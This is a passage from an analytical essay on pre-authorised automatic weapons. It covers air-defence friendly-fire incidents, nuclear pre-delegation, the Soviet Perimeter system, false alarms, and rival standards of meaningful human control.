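Leaving the automatic mode off can also be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles while her Phalanx was on standby, killing 37 sailors. American captains in the Gulf then had good reason to remember the attack when an unidentified aircraft approached.

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's equipment correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. One of them had also picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. The captain authorised the firing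 of two missiles about seven minutes after take-off, and they killed all 290 people on board.

The Navy's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had fitted the data to the attack they expected. Defenders of automatic fire can fairly cite this case, since a doctrine statement limited to low, very fast tracks would not have matched a climbing airliner. But a captain who fears fighters may write a statement that also covers high and slower aircraft.

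The crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* had much worse information. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the ship fired two missiles at American Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The second missed another jet by one or two plane lengths.

The Navy's investigation, summarised in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found that the ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly and that the sailors on watch did not know it was faulty. The data link that shares aircraft positions between ships and aircraft had also been unreliable for weeks. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it was directing. Some of the crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed and mistook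 the returning jets for Houthi cruise missiles.

The captain decided to shoot, and the investigators judged that decision wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy relieved him the following month. It also found that the IFF software fault affected other ships, and had put more than $55 million into correcting Aegis by the time the investigation was released.

Stopping the engagement was also difficult. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The battle watch captain did not order a halt for almost five minutes. The two launches were only about a minute apart, so preventing the second would have required someone to understand the mistake almost at once.

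In March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, which shows how much a prior decision can determine even when a crew launches the missile. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

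The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) records that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry blamed a combination of faults. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to its base matched them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault its crew could not see. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

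The battery also lacked a wider picture of the airspace, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry added that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile.

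### Shots that nobody meant to fire

In February 1991 Iraq launched anti-ship missiles at the battleship USS *Missouri*, which released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode. It fired at the chaff, which matched its target profile, and a few of its rounds hit *Missouri*, which was in the line of fire beyond. Nobody was seriously hurt. A crew that allows automatic fire has to consider where rounds that miss will go, which is hard when ships are moving.

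The second Patriot shooting of 2003 followed from an attempt to restore human control. After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone could recheck a target before a missile was launched. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only meant them to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found an American F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the aircraft's pilot was killed.

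An army board recommended reprimanding the director for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair, and he seems to be right that the director's mistake was easy to make. Under the standby setting, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. A safeguard that depends on everybody remembering the current mode is least reliable in an emergency.

### Why Patriot's supervisors failed

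A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none caused damage or death. But the panel also found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, that air defence units shared too little information, and that the system's "largely automatic" protocol did not suit the conditions. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, which the panel put at roughly 4,000 for each enemy missile.

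Because of this ratio, even a very accurate system can direct a large share of its shots at friendly aircraft. The panel estimated that Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were three million observations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a mistaken shot, the expected number of mistaken shots would be three. With only nine shots at real missiles, a quarter of all engagements would be mistaken. The actual share was close to this. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American batteries, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

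The panel recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. This would help only if operators could catch the computer's mistakes, and Hawley doubts that they reliably can. A general described the job to him as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. People are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, a weakness psychologists have also studied in experiments.

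Some of the weakness was avoidable. Tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the training did not cover this. After the 1991 Gulf War the army cut training and staffed crews with less experienced people, on the mistaken assumption that automated systems require less skill to operate. Hawley had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. American rules required "positive human control" of such systems, but he says nobody clearly defined the term, and that a person sitting at the console could be enough to meet the requirement.

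Requiring human approval can also make a defence ineffective. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this was often impractical against ballistic missiles, because permission could arrive too late. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more of them. Hawley still supports automatic operation against a large missile attack, provided crews learn when to distrust the system.

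In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to a Central Command statement reported in Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. All six crew members survived. Press accounts disagreed on the weapon, according to *Kuveyt’te üç F-15 savaş uçağı nasıl düşürüldü?* in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. The Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, while many experts suspected a Patriot battery. Without a public finding on the cause, the incident is not evidence for or against automatic fire.

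Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, reports that another American fighter probably shot down the American F-16 lost near Iran on 4 December. That makes the loss weaker evidence against automatic defence. Pilots also misidentify aircraft, so a fair judgement of automatic defence has to compare it with pilots rather than with perfection.

### The argument from accepted systems

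Supporters of pre-authorised weapons often argue that the world accepted them long ago. Bode and Watts, using figures from a Stockholm research institute, report that 89 states operate air defence systems, many with automatic features. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, notes that Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have had autonomous functions for decades. States use these systems openly, and the treaty talks have concentrated on newer technology. If the law generally required human approval of every shot, many warships would be breaking it whenever they switched their guns to automatic.

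This argument succeeds against the claim that a person must always approve each engagement, since a ship could be sunk if its crew had to approve each burst. But states have accepted automatic fire mostly at objects, close to what the weapon defends, for a limited time and with a crew beside it. That is little evidence about whether a tank-hunting drone that nobody can call back would be acceptable.

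Limiting automatic fire to objects and small areas, under human supervision, protects people less than it appears to. An aircraft counts as an object, but it has a crew and perhaps passengers. *Jarrett*'s gun defended a small area and still hit another ship. A supervisor who sees only the computer's classification, and has a minute to question it, may add very little protection.

Bode and Watts argue that human control over air defence has become "meaningless" in some targeting decisions. They think decades of use have created an unspoken norm that a passive supervisor is good enough, and that states never debated this norm. They propose that operators must understand how the system selects targets, know its weaknesses and enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question its output. Operators should also be able to abort an attack.

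Their case studies are all failures, so they cannot show how often supervision works. In several of those cases, including *Vincennes*, a person gave the order to fire, which suggests that returning approval to a person is not enough on its own. But the proposed conditions fit the record well. The Patriot crew did not know how broad the software's criteria were, and the crew of *Gettysburg* did not know that their IFF was faulty. ARI similarly argues that design choices largely determine, before a weapon reaches an operator, how well anyone can supervise it. The prior decision that most needs scrutiny may therefore be an engineer's choice of target criteria, made years before a captain switches the system on.

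### Drones over cities and interceptors in orbit

Speed is a much weaker argument for automatic fire when defending a city against drones than when defending a ship. A propeller-driven attack drone flies at around 50 metres per second. If a radar detects it 10 km away, the defenders have about 200 seconds, which is enough for a person to check one drone and approve a shot. The number of drones is a stronger argument, because if 20 arrive together, a single operator handling them all has only about 10 seconds for each.

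A city's airspace may contain airliners, police helicopters and hobby drones, so the ratio of innocent to hostile aircraft could be even higher than it was for Patriot in Iraq. Missed shots and wreckage fall on the people below. Some land-based versions of Phalanx use rounds that self-destruct in the air, which reduces this danger, but fragments still fall. The American exemption from senior review for defensive systems refers to crewed platforms and staffed installations, a description that fits an air base better than a city.

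The precedent therefore applies only partly to cities. It supports automatic fire during a mass attack if the authorities have closed the airspace, which keeps civilian aircraft out roughly as a fence keeps civilians out of a minefield. It doesn't support leaving the automatic mode on all year in case a drone comes. When only a few drones come at a time, operators could approve each target or a small group of tracks they have checked.

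Space-based interceptors could leave very little time for a human decision. The United States is developing them for its planned Golden Dome missile shield, partly to hit long-range missiles while their engines are still burning, a phase that lasts roughly three to five minutes. If that phase lasts 180 seconds, detecting the missile and working out its course takes 45, and an interceptor needs 100 to cover 500 km, people would have 35 seconds to decide. That is hardly enough time to consult the president. On time alone, the case for prior authorisation is as strong as it is for a warship.

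The resemblance is poor in other respects. A ship's captain activates Phalanx when an attack is likely and switches it off afterwards, but a shield against surprise attack would have to be ready all the time. Countries make more than 200 space launches a year, and no country has ever fired a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile at another. For decades, every large rocket the system detected might be a space launch or a test. Advance notice and lists of known launch sites could screen out most of these, although a test from a military base would be harder to exclude.

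An error by a permanent shield in orbit would also be far more dangerous. A mistaken burst from Phalanx can kill an aircraft's crew or damage a nearby ship, but a mistaken interception over Russia or China could look like the start of a war between nuclear powers. Safeguard's designers could tolerate false alarms because they assumed that a nuclear war had already begun, whereas an orbital shield would have to work in peacetime.

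## Nuclear launch authority given in advance

Nuclear planners must allow for the possibility that the person entitled to order a launch, usually a president or prime minister, will be dead or out of contact before he can do so. Three arrangements for dealing with this are easy to confuse. Under pre-delegation, a leader tells a commander in advance that he may launch nuclear weapons in certain conditions, and the commander judges whether those conditions hold. Under launch on warning, the leader decides while the enemy's missiles are still in flight, relying on satellites and radars. Under automatic retaliation, a system launches the missiles or passes on the launch order when its sensors detect an attack.

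Only automatic retaliation is a pre-authorised automatic response, because pre-delegation hands the decision to another person and launch on warning leaves it with the leader but gives him very little time. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described the Soviet timings for launch on warning in a 1992 interview in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Satellites would detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but officers would not consider the attack confirmed until radar tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. If the leaders then took 10 minutes to decide, four would remain. The order needed 13 seconds to reach the launch sites and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready, which left less than three minutes.

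It is disputed whether Soviet leaders ever meant to rely on this. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that they planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before retaliating. Russia's published doctrine has mentioned launch on warning since 2020, although Podvig thinks the mention may be meant to keep an attacker guessing.

### Eisenhower's instructions

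President Eisenhower began pre-delegating authority to use nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, starting with the defence of American airspace. In May 1957 he approved a broader authorisation, and officials spent more than two years turning it into instructions for individual commanders. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains the version for Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles.

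The commander could use nuclear weapons only in an emergency so urgent that the president or his successor clearly could not make the decision. He had to ensure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation", and his authority lapsed once he could reach the president. Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States was allowed only after officials confirmed, by procedures the president had approved, that the attack had "in fact occurred". This wording appears to require more than a radar warning, but the procedures are still secret.

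Attacks on American forces abroad had a separate threshold. According to the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute that obtained many of these documents, the enemy had to attack "major" forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". Border skirmishes did not meet this threshold, but conventional war could. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) gives the example of Warsaw Pact troops overrunning American forces in West Germany without using nuclear weapons. The American commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons if he could not reach the president.

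These conditions leave much more to judgement than the trigger condition of a ship's gun. No sensor can measure an "evident intention", so Eisenhower had to trust the few people he authorised. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The Atlantic commander's version, in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, also instructed him to warn his retaliatory aircrews that they might be recalled before they reached the target area. This safeguard does not work for ballistic missiles, which cannot be recalled after launch.

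The limits were looser for defensive weapons. A 1964 White House summary published by the National Security Archive shows that senior commanders could use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers, or submarines about to launch missiles, without consulting the president. These weapons would explode in the upper atmosphere or at sea. In other cases a commander had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as far as was consistent with preserving his command. If the Soviet Union attacked only American forces abroad, he could strike the attacking forces but had no automatic authority to strike Soviet territory. As with conventional air defence, commanders had the most freedom where a mistake would probably kill the fewest civilians.

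### How the orders went out of date

By 1968 the standing orders were code-named Furtherance. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. According to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012), this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible.

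The 1959 instructions referred to retaliating against "the enemy identified as responsible", so it is unclear why the Furtherance orders included China even if only the Soviet Union had attacked. Burr points out that the first unified American war plan, from 1960, targeted the whole communist bloc at once. Later plans let the president spare individual countries, but the Furtherance orders apparently did not tell commanders to do so in his absence. Careful conditions for responding are of limited use if the only available response is to attack both countries.

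In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the orders, and Walt Rostow, his national security adviser, told him that the existing version "was dangerous". Johnson agreed the next day. Under the new orders, commanders could order a limited response against the appropriate country, and a conventional attack would meet a conventional response. The old orders had stayed in force even though the loss of American nuclear superiority had removed much of the reason for them. Secrecy probably helped keep them in place, because outsiders could not criticise orders they did not know about. Johnson had publicly denied during the 1964 election campaign that any such authority existed.

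It is not publicly known whether any pre-delegation survives in the United States. In 1998 a White House official declined to comment, while other sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

### Locks and sealed letters

Eisenhower's limits were only written instructions, so an officer who ignored them could still have used a weapon in his custody. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to fit locks, then known as permissive links, to all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. In a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described an electro-mechanical lock that kept a weapon inoperable until it received the right number. Some bombs would temporarily get a combination lock over the socket for their arming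 plug.

Wiesner thought the locks would probably give decisive protection against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops in a crisis. They could not yet stop a group that seized a weapon and had time to work on it. He noted that any level of command could hold the number that opened the lock. If headquarters gave it to the officer guarding the weapon, the weapon would be as ready for use as one without a lock.

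A lock therefore enforces the government's decision about who holds the code. If only Washington holds it, a commander with pre-delegated authority has permission to fire weapons he cannot unlock. If the commander also holds it, the lock can stop his subordinates from firing without his approval, but it does not protect against his own mistakes.

Britain relies on people and procedures to control its nuclear missile submarines, and by most accounts a crew can physically launch without a code from London. Each new prime minister handwrites "letters of last resort" telling the commanders of the four submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letters stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The options reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, leaving the choice to the commander and placing the submarine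 under an ally's command.

A submarine commander may open the prime minister's letter only after checks meant to establish that the government is gone, reportedly including whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. If the letter contains an order to retaliate, the prime minister made that decision before the war began, perhaps years before, without knowing who would attack or why. The commander and his crew must still verify the situation and carry out the order. They could refuse, or notice that the order no longer made sense. But the Navy trains its crews to launch when properly ordered, and a submerged crew may know little about what has happened.

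### Perimeter and the "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter to get a launch order through after an attack had destroyed the normal chain of command. Well-protected command missiles would take off and transmit launch codes directly to the missiles that had survived. Western writers often call the system the Dead Hand, though some Soviet officials used that name only for an automatic trigger for the command missiles. Rijmenants (2010), summarising an interview with the former Soviet official Vitalii Kataev, describes it as one of two such triggers.

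Podvig describes how the system was supposed to work. In peacetime the Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the leaders could send a "preliminary command" that opened the channels for such an order. It also authorised a reserve command post to issue the order if its officers established that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that they had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. A false alarm from a satellite could not satisfy these conditions.

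It is disputed whether Russia inherited a doomsday machine. The American researcher Bruce Blair claimed in the early 1990s that it had, and The Independent reported that other specialists thought this unlikely but possible. Korobushin supported the claim in 1992, saying that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would have triggered the command missiles, so that there was "no need for anyone to push a button". When his interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set off the system, Korobushin answered that it was not on and would be activated only in a crisis.

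Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, gave a different account. In the early 1980s he visited Perimeter's bunkers, where, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), a handful of duty officers might have had to decide whether to launch. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* summarises a similar account from a magazine. In that account, if Perimeter's conditions were met, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in the bunker, who might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

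Podvig's evidence favours Yarynich's account. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed switching on an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and warning the enemy that they had done so. The idea did not win enough support among leaders, and the system never operated that way. Korobushin may have been describing what the equipment could do, or a mode its designers wanted. He had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, so his testimony cannot simply be dismissed, but the record of his interview is a summary his interviewers prepared from notes.

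Perimeter therefore probably required human decisions at two points, when the leaders sent the preliminary command and when the duty officers ordered the launch. How much freedom those officers had is unknown. They would have been cut off from their superiors, with little information except the readings that had just given them authority to launch. They could still have questioned whether the war made sense, or refused to kill millions of people when doing so no longer served a purpose.

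Perimeter apparently still exists. Russian Defense Policy, a blog on the Russian military, quotes retired general Viktor Yesin as saying that it works and has been improved. It is not publicly known whether the improvements changed the role of the duty officers.

### What people added in the false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a test had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Officers dismissed the alarm within minutes, after checking the satellites and radars directly. The test data had not affected these sources, and they showed no missiles.

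On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed incoming missiles, in numbers that changed without any pattern. A failed computer chip was corrupting the messages that reported how many missiles the sensors had detected. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers noticed that the numbers made no sense and that the sensors showed nothing. The fault recurred three days later. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) argues that keeping a human in the loop does not fully solve the problem. The 1980 case supports this, because officers would have had much less reason to doubt a single display showing a steady, plausible number.

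The most famous false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, when satellites appeared to show several missiles launched from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov reported a false alarm, although his crew had found no fault in the equipment or software. The visual picture did not confirm the launches, and he knew that the new satellite system was unreliable. He also reasoned that an American surprise attack was unlikely and would involve more than a few missiles. Investigators later blamed the way the software processed the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

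Podvig thinks that the many accounts crediting Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate the danger. The alarm had apparently reached the General Staff automatically, and there is no evidence that officers there were preparing to act on it. At most, the leaders could have issued the preliminary command, and they would then have waited for explosions that never came. Petrov judged correctly, but the Soviet policy of waiting probably did more to prevent a nuclear war than any single officer did.

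In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, according to Podvig, because the officers at the others recognised that it was a mistake. Such doubt can be useful, but it could have delayed the officers if the order had been real, a delay that advocates of automatic retaliation want to remove.

A rough calculation shows how much a human check could reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every five years. If it launched missiles automatically, the average time until an accidental war would be five years. If officers recognised 99 out of 100 false alarms, it would be 500 years. The check would probably be weakest in a prolonged crisis, when the danger is greatest. Officers might then recognise only 90 out of 100, which would shorten the average to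 50 years.

These alarms are evidence against launching automatically on warning. They are less relevant to a system like Perimeter, which waits for explosions and the loss of the leadership. The trigger condition can matter as much as whether a person gives the final order. A president who launches on warning could start a war because of a faulty chip, while an automatic system that waits for explosions would not launch on that false warning.

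### The case for automatic retaliation

The main argument for automatic retaliation is that it removes an attacker's reason to kill the other side's leaders, since a sudden strike on the capital would not prevent a response. Automation also makes the threat of retaliation more believable, because a surviving officer might see no point in retaliating for a country that no longer exists. In 2019 two American strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build such a system using AI, because faster and stealthier missiles were leaving the president too little time to respond.

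In magazine interviews quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Zheleznyakov, argued that Perimeter makes leaders more patient by assuring retaliation. A leader who sees an uncertain warning can wait, because retaliation will follow even if the warning is real and he dies. This is a good argument for a command system that survives an attack, but it does not show that the system should be automatic, since a duty officer in a bunker gives the leader nearly the same assurance.

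The system can also deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Yarynich called it "utter stupidity" to keep the Dead Hand secret. But announcing the system is also dangerous, because the enemy might take the activation of an automatic mode as a sign that an attack was imminent.

One objection is that nobody can test such a system under realistic conditions, and a single failure could kill hundreds of millions of people. RAND analysts treat a false indication by Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war, alongside an early-warning false alarm and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia. Requiring several independent signals reduces the risk, but one event can produce more than one of them. For example, a nuclear accident near a command centre could cause both an explosion and a loss of communications.

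An automatic response could also escalate a conflict even if the sensors work perfectly. A real explosion might result from an accident, an unauthorised launch or a limited strike after which both governments would prefer to stop. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single detonation. An automatic system cannot hold back in such a case unless its designers anticipated it, and it cannot negotiate an end to the war. Johnson's advisers changed the Furtherance orders for similar reasons, although those orders still went to human commanders.

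The case for automatic retaliation looks weak for any country with submarines that can survive an attack. Britain's letters of last resort let it threaten retaliation after the loss of its government without automating the launch. The case is stronger for a country whose few missiles are all near its capital, but such a country also has the least room for error.

### What governments have promised

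In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. The American defence act for fiscal year 2025 says AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. In November 2024, the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

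The American-Chinese wording is much narrower than the wording that the three Western governments used. It covers only the decision, so a president who launches because an AI system has misread a satellite image has still kept human control over the decision. The Western wording also covers actions critical to "informing" the decision, which include early warning, where the failures of 1979, 1980 and 1983 occurred. Neither wording prohibits pre-delegation, because a commander who decides to launch under delegated authority is also a human in control of the decision.

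The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further by demanding human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". This wording covers systems with or without AI, so it would cover an automatic mode of the kind Korobushin described, which would need only simple sensors and fixed rules. The resolution also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which command systems that use AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

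The United Nations adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it, and Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear-weapon state supported it. Three of the opponents had already promised human control, so their votes do not show that they want automatic launch. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a wider hostility to international rules on AI. The resolution is not legally binding and asks governments only to report voluntarily on what they have done, so outsiders cannot check whether a person remains in a system like Perimeter.

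The divide remained in 2026. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In October, India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In early December, parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

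## What counts as human control

Governments have promised human control over nuclear weapons without defining it. Campaigners, officials and scholars have tried harder to define it for conventional weapons, because the definition could determine which weapons a treaty would allow.

Nearly everyone in this debate rejects both machines that apply force without any human control and human control that is only nominal. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) illustrates the second with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it without knowing what he is shooting at. The rival standards differ over how much more a person must know and do, and whether he can do it all in advance.

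### The rival standards

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper that set three requirements for it. The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason for attacking a particular object, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a deliberate act. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (Article 36, 2016) called for such control over every individual attack.

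None of this clearly requires a person to approve each shot. A captain who switches on a ship's gun because missiles are approaching acts deliberately and knows roughly what the gun will do, so he probably meets all three requirements.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of these weapons, proposed a much stricter version in 2014. It requires a commander to fully understand the area under attack and to notice and respond to any changes since the attack was planned. The commander also needs enough time to think about the target and the likely accidental harm, and a quick way to abort the attack. A ship's gun in automatic mode fails this test because nobody has time to deliberate about each incoming missile.

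Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have fought without perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Taken literally, the stricter version would forbid most artillery. They instead propose three components of human control. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that their action is lawful. The weapon must be properly designed and tested, and people properly trained, so that they have effective control over it.

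On this view, automatic air defences are already under meaningful human control, because people set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the system and can switch it off. Basing the standard on accepted practice keeps it realistic, but also makes it hard to use the standard to condemn anything that armed forces already do. The think tank CNAS (2015), which published the paper, told governments that describing control in this way did not mean they should adopt the concept.

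*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) developed the campaigners' idea further; Moyes was a managing partner of Article 36. The paper calls for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and a user who has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings. It also requires that a person start the weapon while that information is still relevant, that somebody be accountable, and that there be a capacity to intervene in time. If a weapon works too fast for people to intervene, another system or process may do so.

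Roff and Moyes's strictest demand is for human control over each attack. A general who approves a campaign doesn't thereby control the attacks within it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to and makes a new legal judgement. But Roff and Moyes accept that one attack can include several uses of force against several objects, and that the law does not settle how far apart these can be or how long the attack can last. If a drone destroys 30 tanks across a district in a day, a critic could count 30 attacks and its commander only one. They worry that "attack" will come to mean whatever a weapon can do on a single order, which would leave the requirement of human judgement with very little effect.

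The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that the phrase has no formal definition and does not require constant control by an operator. In 2016 the American mission to the United Nations said the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a gun over open sea needs less supervision than the same gun over a city. But the phrase sets no minimum, so it is hard to name a weapon that would clearly fail the requirement.

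British policy requires "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement", as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Under the 2022 policy paper behind this wording, that involvement could be real-time supervision or control exercised by setting the system's operational parameters. Britain therefore uses the campaigners' phrase while accepting, at least in principle, that a person can exercise control entirely beforehand. In September 2025, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement, but governments can interpret that phrase in very different ways.

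The choice of standard also affects which weapons count as autonomous. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. An automatic naval gun is autonomous under the American definition whatever its crew does, but it fits the paper's description of a fully autonomous weapon only if the crew's control is not meaningful.

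### Controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

A more practical approach, taken in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross, is to divide the measures that give a person control into three types. Controls on the weapon limit its targets, area of operation, running time and effects, and include any means of deactivating it. Controls on the environment keep civilians away or confine the weapon to places without them. Controls through supervision let a person watch the weapon and intervene.

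One type of control can partly make up for the lack of another, as fences and signs are meant to do for a minefield that nobody supervises.

Boulanin and colleagues also explain when a person can rely on a decision made at activation. It may be reasonable to assume that everything matching the target profile will be a lawful target if the profile covers only things that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles, and their status will not change while the weapon is on. A bridge is a military target only while its use or location makes it one, so the same assumption about a bridge can be wrong an hour after activation. They conclude that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings.

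Their conclusion depends partly on when an attack begins. Some lawyers say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues date it from activation, because from then on the weapon endangers anything in its area that fits the target profile, even if the sensor has not yet found it. This seems the better view for pre-authorised weapons, because it makes somebody answer for the whole period that the weapon is on. If the attack began only at detection, it might begin when nobody was paying attention.

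### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general theory in 2018. They adapted it from work on free will and moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Their theory sets two conditions.

The first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, including its people and machines, to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. If there is good reason not to fire, the system should not fire. The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who designed or used it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

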